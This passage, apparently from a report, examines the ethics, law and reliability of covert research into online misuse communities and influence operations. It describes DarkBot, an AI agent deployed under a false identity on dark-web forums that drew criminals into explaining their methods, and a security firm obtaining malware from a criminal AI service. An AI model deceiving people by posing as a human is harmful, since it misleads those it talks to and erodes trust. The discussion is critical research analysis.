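Covert researchers can also increase the activity they are studying. On the dark-web forum that Sundriyal and colleagues also studied, threads that DarkBot joined had a median of nine messages from other users, compared with six in similar threads. On the other main forum, the medians were 18 and 7. Bossi and colleagues treat the extra messages as a sign of success. Some of the difference may come from how the threads were chosen, because the comparison wasn't randomised.

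But if DarkBot does get criminals to explain more of their methods, other criminals can read their public answers. DarkBot's rules forbid it to encourage or assist crime, but don't address this risk. On a forum where newcomers learn to make sexual deepfakes, a series of well-chosen questions about technique could lead members to write better instructions than they would have written on their own.

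Conway points out that covert accounts can also make a small group look bigger than it is to other researchers, the police or journalists. In October 2025, DarkBot discussed a hacking technique that had appeared a month earlier. Sundriyal and colleagues' data run to January 2026, so they may have counted DarkBot as a member if it posted in any of the nine communities they collected. A hundred or so messages would make no difference to totals as large as theirs, but a few more bots could make a difference in a smaller forum.

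Deceptive research can also damage trust. After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people on r/ChangeMyView could still believe that they were talking to other people. For *Beyond the Individual* (2025), Zent, Yong and colleagues held workshops with members of four online communities, including Wikipedia and a site for people recovering from addiction. The members judged research mainly by whether it helped or hindered their community's purpose.

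That standard gives an absurd result for a forum for abusive images, because hindering the forum's purpose would be good. Zent and colleagues recognise this and write that their framework best suits research that shares the community's values. So a misuse community has no strong claim to protection as a community, although its members still have claims as individuals. Everyone else's trust matters more. If it becomes normal for researchers to pose as abuse survivors or fellow patients, support groups will have good reason to suspect newcomers and turn away researchers who ask openly.

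### Danger to the researcher

Research ethics grew out of medicine, where the researcher has more power than the subject, but a researcher who studies a hostile group may be the more vulnerable one. *Risky Research*, a 2025 Association of Internet Researchers guide by Marwick, Kaufman and colleagues, deals only with risks to researchers. It says that ethics rules strongly discourage covert research, but that such research may be necessary to prevent harassment or doxxing (publishing someone's private details).

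Safety is therefore a reason both for and against using a false name. The name protects a researcher until somebody sees through it, and then the deception may make the group angrier. Conway lists the usual forms of retaliation, including hoax calls meant to send armed police to the target's home. She adds that women often pose as men in extremist forums to avoid abuse, and that young academics without permanent jobs have the most to lose when harassers contact an employer. Members of a deepfake forum can also make sexual images of the researcher from a staff photograph.

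Marwick and colleagues recommend that junior researchers avoid using their own phones and laptops, set up a separate email address, and choose whether to put their names on the publication. They also suggest saving pages to avoid revisiting the live site.

Disturbing material harms researchers more often than retaliation does. People who view atrocities on an office computer can develop the same symptoms as people in the field, such as depression, nausea and chest pains. Marwick and colleagues advise taking regular breaks, avoiding distressing material in the evening and budgeting for therapy in the grant application. They found no evidence that such work converts researchers to extremism.

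### What the law allows

A researcher who opens a false account often breaks the platform's terms of service. Marwick and colleagues warn that this can lead to lawsuits and even criminal charges, citing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Facebook, for example, sent legal letters to academics studying political advertising on its site, and banned them in 2021.

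Researchers in the United States now seem to face less criminal risk just for breaking a site's terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court ruled that researchers who wanted to create fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination would not commit a crime under the hacking law by breaking the sites' terms. A company can still sue or close the account. A criminal forum is unlikely to sue, but the messaging service that hosts a group might.

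In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) usually applies to pseudonymous posts too, because someone may be able to work out who wrote them. It gives extra protection to information about matters such as health, political opinions and sex life. One exception covers information that a person has "manifestly made public" about themselves, such as an extremist's public manifesto, but not a woman's photograph that someone else has posted in a deepfake group. A researcher who records details about her needs another legal basis, such as the GDPR's provision for scientific research, which requires safeguards.

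Bossi and colleagues show what compliance can involve. They wrote a formal assessment of the privacy risks, scrambled usernames as soon as they collected them, and published a general notice on the university's website instead of warning people individually. They ran the language models on their own computers so that no data left the university. Jeannot and colleagues, by contrast, used ChatGPT to extract prices and roles from forum threads.

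The strictest limits concern sexual images of children. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess them, with no exemption for researchers. A narrow defence covers someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. Asking for such images is also an offence. The law also covers some AI-made images, including ones that look just like photographs of a real child and ones altered to show an identifiable child.

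The law in England and Wales is slightly more flexible. Someone charged with possessing such an image can argue that they had a "legitimate reason". In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the court accepted that genuine research could qualify, but said courts may be sceptical of the claim. The courts also treat downloading an image as "making" it, a separate and more serious offence. The legitimate-reason defence doesn't apply to that offence, and the exception that does is mainly for investigating crime.

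A covert researcher could commit these offences by accident. Some messaging apps save images automatically when a user opens a chat, and a crawler saves whatever it is programmed to save. This is a practical reason to collect only text, as Medeiros and colleagues did. Jeannot and colleagues also downloaded no images automatically. A researcher should not enter a closed group where members are known to share images of children, even with automatic downloads turned off, and should report the group to the police or a hotline.

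The duty to report crime varies by country. Marwick and colleagues write that researchers in the United States and Britain have no legal obligation to report illegal content, although they may have a moral one. Conway notes that in many EU countries, failing to report certain planned offences, such as a terrorist attack, is a crime. A researcher who joins a violent group should learn the local law first, because it may prevent them from keeping a promise of confidentiality.

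### Academics, journalists, companies and police

| Who investigates | Who reviews the plan | How much deception the rules allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academics | An ethics committee | Often concealment for reading only, with more in exceptional cases |
| Journalists | Editors | Whatever the public interest can justify under their own codes |
| Companies and campaign groups | Usually only their own managers or lawyers | No common rule |
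| Police | Officials with legal power to authorise the operation | A false identity, and sometimes buying illegal goods, with authorisation |

Police have the most power to deceive people, and the law controls them most closely. In many countries they must show that an undercover operation is legal, necessary and proportionate. In Britain, an officer who uses a false identity to build a relationship online generally needs formal authorisation. Vazquez Llorente writes that scandals led to calls for this kind of oversight.

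Journalists answer to editors and the courts, and the GDPR lets EU countries exempt journalism from some of its requirements. Marwick and colleagues point out that academics who interview powerful or deceptive people face ethical rules that journalists don't. A university researcher might therefore have to give up a project that a reporter could carry out.

Campaign groups and security companies have the fewest outside checks on covert work. Sophos, for example, asked a criminal AI service for a malicious program and received one, and no independent body had to approve the request. The request deceived nobody directly because it went to a machine. But with the same freedom, a company could send a hundred false profiles into a support group. Vazquez Llorente uses the term "online exceptionalism" for people's habit of accepting from campaigners what they would consider illegal or unethical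 from anyone else.

Handing the results to the police doesn't solve the problem. She writes that police may accept material collected through a false account if the investigator didn't interact with members, the group had no strict entry process, and other precautions, such as a chain of custody, were in place. Paying for information can also make it harder to use. Investigators who hope to support a prosecution therefore have a practical reason to intrude as little as possible.

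### Conditions on which the guidelines agree

Vazquez Llorente gives investigators ten questions to ask before entering a private group. Her questions overlap a good deal with the advice of Conway and of Sen and colleagues, although they write about different kinds of research:

- Decide what you want to find out, and why it matters to people outside the project, before you join.
- Check that you can't get the information in a less intrusive way. Vazquez Llorente also asks whether the investigator reasonably believes that it exists only in that group.
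- Deceive people as little as possible. It is better to give no reason for joining, or a vague one, than a false one.
- Weigh the risks to members, to outsiders and to later investigations, and don't publish personal details without a strong reason.
- Write down the reasoning and have someone else examine it. Conway wants researchers to publish more of these decisions so that others can learn from them.

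Marwick and colleagues add that a team should decide in advance how it will handle illegal material and threats, and should not leave its most junior member to deal with them alone.

Suppose a Telegram group advertises a nudification service, has 40,000 members and posts its invitation link on public websites. A researcher who joined under a neutral pseudonym, collected only text and never wrote anything would meet most of these conditions, as long as the same information wasn't available on the open web. Sending an AI agent to question the customers would be much harder to justify, because the researcher can already read the advertisements and prices in the group.

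If a group has 30 members and asks each newcomer to contribute an image, no academic guideline would support joining it. The right step is to give the police whatever led the researcher to the group.

The difficult case is a private group of a few hundred people whose administrator asks every applicant why they want to join. A vague answer might be enough, but if it isn't, the researcher has to lie directly to the administrator, and the guidelines disagree on whether that is acceptable. An ethics committee might reasonably allow it for a group that seems to be selling images of real victims, but refuse it for one where people talk to chatbots about their eating disorders.

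## How accurate and how useful has influence-operation research been?

Investigating people is easier to justify ethically when the findings are reliable and useful. Influence-operation researchers have published claims for about a decade, long enough for court cases, leaks and platform records to confirm some and discredit others.

### Claims that held up

The best-known success concerns the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in Saint Petersburg. *The Agency*, a New York Times Magazine article by Adrian Chen, linked it to the Louisiana chemical-plant hoax in June 2015. US prosecutors indicted the company and 13 Russians in February 2018. Prigozhin had long denied any connection to the company, but in February 2023 he said he had founded it.

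Researchers were also right about a campaign called Doppelganger. In September 2022, EU DisinfoLab described a network of websites that imitated European newspapers to spread Russian propaganda. Meta blamed two Russian companies that December. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 of the campaign's web domains and published internal records. Journalists separately obtained a large set of documents leaked from one of the companies. Both the records and the leaked documents supported Meta's attribution.

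The third case is Spamouflage. Meta tied it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement in August 2023, a few months after US prosecutors charged Chinese police officers with harassing dissidents through fake accounts. In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked for help polishing status reports on "cyber special operations". One report named a website that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents. The same unusual name appeared in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024. Another prompt described a fake obituary for a living dissident, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on a matching hoax in 2023.

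Only OpenAI can see those prompts, but the criminal charges against the police officers and the Voice of America story came from people with no access to them.

These famous cases show that researchers can be right about hard questions, but they don't give an error rate. Nobody has checked a random sample of the field's claims.

### Mistakes

In October 2018, Twitter published an archive of 3,841 accounts that it had linked to the Internet Research Agency. In 2019 it publicly reattributed 228 of them, about 6%, to Venezuela, saying it had found stronger evidence of a link to that country. Researchers who had already downloaded the archive were left with Venezuelan accounts labelled as Russian, and many academics have used Twitter's lists to train or test detection software.

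The Hamilton 68 dashboard did more damage. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank, launched it in August 2017 to track the topics discussed by about 600 accounts linked to Russian influence efforts. The Alliance kept the list of accounts secret, and journalists regularly reported that "Russian bots" were pushing the topics on the dashboard.

In January 2023, the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter emails about the dashboard. Twitter employees had identified the 644 accounts on its list, 36 of which were registered in Russia. Yoel Roth, a senior member of Twitter's safety team, had warned colleagues that the dashboard would make ordinary conservative conversation look Russian, but Twitter had not said so publicly.

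The Alliance replied that it had never claimed that all the accounts were bots or under Russian control. It said it had always explained that some belonged to people who chose to repeat Russian themes, and that it had tried to correct journalists who got this wrong. This fairly describes what it had published. But because the list was secret, outsiders could not check how many of the accounts had any connection to Russia. The dashboard's 2019 replacement avoided this problem by following openly declared government officials and state media.

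Researchers and officials have also mistaken individual people for bots. In April 2018, The Guardian reported on a British government analysis that described two prolific accounts as Russian bots. One belonged to a British man, who then gave Sky News a live interview. The other belonged to a Syrian-Australian commentator who had appeared on video many times. Both had argued, as the Russian government did, that a chemical attack in Syria was staged, but sharing a government's position doesn't show that an account is automated.

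Academic studies had a similar problem on a larger scale. Many used Botometer, a tool from Indiana University that scores how automated a Twitter account seems. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots and found no bots among them. Most plainly belonged to ordinary people. Some of the tool's developers partly addressed the problem in *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) by advising researchers not to simply call every account above a certain score a bot.

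The most embarrassing case involved deliberate deception. In December 2018, The New York Times reported that the company New Knowledge had taken part in a secret project during Alabama's 2017 Senate election. The technology billionaire Reid Hoffman funded the project, which cost about $100,000. Participants posed as conservative Alabamians on a Facebook page and tried to divide Republican voters. An internal report boasted of planting the idea that a Russian botnet was supporting Roy Moore, the Republican candidate. Moore lost by about 22,000 votes, but there is no good evidence that the project affected the result.

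Jonathon Morgan, the company's chief executive, said it was a small experiment to learn how such tactics worked and that he had not meant to influence the election. He could not explain the report's claims about depressing Republican turnout. Hoffman apologised and said he had not known what his money was paying for. Facebook suspended Morgan's account and four others.

The Times published the story two days after the Senate Intelligence Committee released New Knowledge's report on Russian interference. DiResta, the report's lead author, had joined the company after the Alabama election. The report's data came from the platforms, so the Alabama project doesn't make the report's findings wrong, but critics had an obvious reason to distrust the company.

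A shared rule that researchers publish their account lists, or let an outsider audit them, would probably have exposed the weakness of Hamilton 68 much earlier. Jackson and Smith report that in a 2020 survey of people who work on influence operations, a third of respondents named the absence of shared standards as an important concern. They warn that a wrong attribution could lead a government to impose sanctions on an innocent country.

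### How far campaigns spread

Correctly identifying who ran a campaign doesn't show that the campaign was important. In 2020 Nimmo, then at Graphika, published the Breakout Scale so that investigators could compare campaigns. Its six categories are based on where a campaign's messages have travelled, because investigators can usually see that even when they can't tell whether the messages changed anyone's mind.

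| Category | Where the messages have spread | Examples from OpenAI's 2026 reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese campaign about tariffs and OpenAI |
| 2 | Several platforms without reaching new communities, or several communities on one platform | Iranian batches of comments |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | International Burke Institute (lower end) |
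| 4 | Mainstream media | Iranian articles under false names |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat them | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None |

In OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), none of the five campaigns rated above category 2. In February 2026, OpenAI put two campaigns at the low end of category 4 because news sites in Argentina and Africa had published their articles, and a third at the top of category 3. Two Chinese campaigns in June rated categories 1 and 2, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own accounts. In October, Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that reached category 5.

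A higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. The Argentine campaign, which promoted an alleged Russian cult leader, reached category 4 because regional news sites seem to have carried some of its articles, though its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers. The campaign by Rybar, a Russian network, ranked lower, at the top of category 3, although Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers and one of its AI-written tweets had more than 150,000 views.

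The rise from 2 to 5 is also not proof that AI has made propaganda more effective. OpenAI usually did not see the Dark Clark operators use ChatGPT to write campaign material, and it wrote that both October operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before generative AI. Bot Mutiny reports that, among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed, those that got material into real news outlets tended to spread further than those that relied on fake accounts.

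In the Rybar case, a user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different accounts. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed, with 57 views, came from an account with 827. Six tweets are weak evidence, but the size of the audience seems to have depended on who posted the text and hardly at all on the wording.

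The scores also depend on judgments that can turn out to be too generous. In 2024, OpenAI placed the Russian operation Stop News in category 3, largely because of its apparent partnerships with other organisations. When OpenAI checked again in 2025, the operation's main X account had 172 followers and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Similarly, an article "published by a news outlet" may not have been reviewed by the outlet's staff. According to Bot Mutiny, one of the places that carried the Iranian articles was the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before they appear.

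### Did Russian tweets change American minds?

The Breakout Scale does not measure persuasion. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence on that in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election*. They surveyed almost 1,500 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and, with the users' permission, collected posts from the accounts those users followed. The researchers could then estimate who could have seen the Russian posts and compare each person's attitudes before and after.

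About 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from Russian accounts, and strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats and independents. During the last month of the campaign, an average user could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news organisations. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

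The people who saw the most Russian posts mostly preferred Donald Trump already, and they saw far more posts from other sources. An earlier study by Bail, Guay and colleagues (2020) followed 1,239 American Twitter users for a month in late 2017 and also found no substantial effect from interacting with accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency.

Neither result shows that Russia's interference had no effect. Eady and colleagues did not study Facebook or Instagram, where the agency was also active, or the emails that Russian intelligence stole from Democrats and leaked. They could see which posts appeared in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. A sample of this size also can't detect a very small effect, which matters because fewer than 80,000 votes across three states decided the election. Still, their finding contradicts the claim that Russian tweets persuaded large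 numbers of Americans. People who cited the agency's total audience as evidence of its influence overstated the case.

### Measuring harm that needs no audience

Reach is a poor measure when a campaign targets one person. The Chinese "cyber special operations" included a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views when OpenAI checked, so it would score very low on the Breakout Scale. But the same user's reports also described fake obituaries, attacks on dissidents' mental health, and thousands of false complaints meant to get a critic's X account restricted. OpenAI found that X had restricted the account, but couldn't confirm that the complaints were the reason.

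OpenAI ran into this limit in another Chinese case, which it called Vague Focus. It rated the public posts at the low end of category 2 and wrote that it lacked the evidence to assess the impact of the operation's social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access).

For a sexual deepfake forum, the number of victims would be a better measure than the number of viewers. Surveys can find people who never appear in a forum's posts. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 young Americans for a 2025 study, and about one in 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. But a survey misses anyone who doesn't know an image exists, and it can't link a victim to a particular community. Researchers who count the people in posted images know where the images came from, but they miss any that stayed private.

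Revenue is a useful measure for commercial apps and sellers. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, analysed 85 nudification sites in July 2025 and estimated that they had an average of 18.5 million visitors a month and might earn up to $36 million a year. Such revenue estimates depend on assumptions about how many visitors pay. Payment companies could provide actual figures, and a fall in revenue would be good evidence that a takedown had worked.

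Counting output suits hosted tools, where the provider logs every image. It measures harm less well, because one person can make 500 images of the same celebrity while another makes a single image of a classmate. A monitor could track new victims, sales and output separately and check whether they rise and fall together. If output rises while the number of victims stays flat, existing users are probably making more, but if both rise, new people are probably getting involved.

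### What takedowns achieve

Operators lose time when platforms remove their accounts. The user behind the campaign against Takaichi wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days, which may be one reason so few people saw it. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, but two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on the operators' own equipment.

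Exposure rarely ends an operation that a state wants to continue. Doppelganger was still generating comments with ChatGPT in 2024, well over a year after EU DisinfoLab exposed it. Graphika was still reporting on Spamouflage in October 2026, seven years after Nimmo named it.

Misuse communities don't have a government behind them, so they may be easier to disrupt. Two studies of Reddit offer the best evidence, though neither concerns AI. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) examined Reddit's 2015 ban of two hateful forums. Many members left the site, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

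Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both shrank, with fewer posts and newcomers, but members of one, a forum for Trump supporters, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before. A takedown may therefore leave a smaller but more committed group in a place where researchers can see less.

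The results on Telegram look worse. The platform removed more than 43.5 million channels and groups in 2025. Open Measures, a company that sells tools for searching fringe platforms, compared samples of Telegram posts from 2024, 2025 and 2026. According to *43,5 миллиона удаленных каналов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, criminals stayed on Telegram, opened new accounts and renamed their channels. Sellers of stolen data had hidden in groups named after American political movements, but by 2026 more of them were using groups that appeared to be about cryptocurrency. Telegram had removed only two of seven groups with political names.

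Open Measures found about four times as many posts with signs of cybercrime in its 2026 sample as in its 2025 sample, but that doesn't mean crime quadrupled. Automated accounts wrote some of the posts, and sellers who keep losing channels have a reason to post the same advertisement more often. The comparison also depends on how the company drew each sample. Nobody can say whether Telegram's channel removals failed or limited a growing problem without knowing what would have happened if it had removed fewer channels.

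Security companies also disagree about this. Check Point's *Telegram’s Crackdown in 2026 and Why Cyber Criminals Are Still Winning* (2026), like Open Measures, reports that the criminal groups aren't shrinking. But Kaspersky sees the early stages of migration away from Telegram, because sellers struggle to build a reliable business when their shops keep disappearing. Both could be right if established sellers are leaving while spammers multiply. All three companies sell monitoring services, so each benefits if customers believe criminals are still active somewhere.

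### When a forum closes and a law changes

The clearest recent case for AI misuse came in May 2026, when 4chan abruptly closed its board for adult image requests, which had been one of the busiest places for making sexual deepfakes. The community that Medeiros and colleagues studied had moved six months earlier, probably to this board. The platform duties in America's TAKE IT DOWN Act came into force the same month as the closure. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones, and penalises platforms that ignore requests to remove them.

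Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, a study published in September with the American Sunlight Project, searched 4chan's technology board for 41 terms related to AI image-making. It found more than 36,000 posts between 20 May and 8 September, or about 320 a day. The number rose in late June and jumped in early August. Users shared dozens of guides to image models, including instructions for running them on their own computers. The guides rarely mentioned sexual images of real people, but the threads regularly attracted users who said they wanted to make them.

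Open Measures links the increase to the closure and the law, which is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 41 terms also match harmless discussions, so the researchers ran narrower searches that added terms for explicit images. Those results often rose at the same times as the general discussion, as one would expect if a newly released model had excited everybody. The posts are anonymous, so nobody can show that the same people moved from one board to the other. The published counts start on 20 May, so they are hard to compare with the months before.

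If Open Measures is right, the change is partly good news. Victims suffer less harm when images are made privately and not shared, and newcomers have to learn much more than when they could simply post a request. But the law mainly targets publication, and private use of an open-weight model leaves almost no evidence. A fall in public images would then look like success even if people were making just as many images overall.

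### Do reports lead to action?

Reports on AI misuse have sometimes produced quick results. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of image links that developers had used to train image generators. LAION, the German non-profit that published the collection, took it offline within days. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed, but models trained on the old version remained in circulation.

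Advertising is harder to stop. In January 2025, the researcher Alexios Mantzarlis reported that one nudification app had run more than 8,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms in two weeks. Meta removed advertisements, but journalists found hundreds more from similar apps that June. Meta then sued the Hong Kong company behind the first app, saying it had repeatedly evaded Meta's review process. Although Mantzarlis had identified a specific advertiser and Meta could act against it, Meta took about five months to go beyond removing individual advertisements.

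Exposing an influence operation can also help the people running it. Leaked documents show that the Russian company behind the Doppelganger campaign collected Western reports about itself and presented them to clients as evidence of success. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that this anxious coverage had helped the campaign more than its own posts had.

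Public reports can draw people to the misuse communities they describe. Reddit's original deepfake forum had about 15,000 subscribers in late January 2018, after Motherboard had written about it, and about 90,000 when Reddit banned it two weeks later. A free app that made deepfakes much easier to create came out in the same period, so press coverage doesn't explain all of the growth, but many people surely heard of the forum that way. Researchers can leave out the names of sites and tools to avoid publicizing them, but this makes it harder for others to check their work. Giving the full details to platforms and police and publishing only the totals seems a good compromise.

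### Pressure on the field

Since 2022, American politicians and courts have examined whether some influence-operation researchers helped the government censor its citizens. The dispute centres on the Election Integrity Partnership, which four groups formed for the 2020 election: the Stanford Internet Observatory, a University of Washington centre, Graphika and DFRLab. Its staff looked for false claims about voting and reported some of them to social media platforms. According to the partnership's own report, the platforms labelled, removed or restricted about 35% of the links it flagged.

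Critics, led by Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, argue that the partnership let officials do indirectly what the Constitution forbids them to do themselves. Stanford students who had interned at CISA, the federal agency responsible for election security, helped come up with the idea for the partnership. The committee published an email in which the head of DFRLab told colleagues that the groups had set it up at CISA's request. Most of the posts in question came from Americans, not foreign agents. Critics also cite Hamilton 68 as evidence that the field treated conservative opinions as a foreign threat.

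Stanford replied that CISA neither founded, funded nor controlled the partnership, and that the platforms made their own decisions. The platforms left most of the flagged links alone, which supports the latter claim. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs in a related lawsuit against federal officials had not shown that they had the right to sue. The Court did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

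The critics' concern was reasonable. Researchers who began by looking for foreign operators with false identities had moved on to judging what Americans said about their own elections, and they did this while in contact with the government. But the response went much further than correcting this. Stanford's observatory lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional demands that cost the university millions of dollars, although Stanford said its work on child safety would continue. That work included the LAION study, which had nothing to do with elections.

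In 2025, the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, closed the State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda, and cancelled National Science Foundation grants for research on misinformation. That December, it barred five Europeans from the United States for allegedly pressuring American platforms to censor Americans. Two of them run HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. In January 2026, the United States announced that it would leave the European centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats, which include influence operations.

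Companies now produce a larger share of the public evidence, and their interests may conflict with neutral reporting. When OpenAI reported in June 2026 that Chinese accounts were stirring up opposition to American data centres, CyberScoop pointed out that the company was not neutral because it was trying to raise money to build data centres. OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving the opposition, and it gave the campaigns low scores. But only OpenAI could see the prompts, and fewer independent researchers now remain to check the rest of the evidence.
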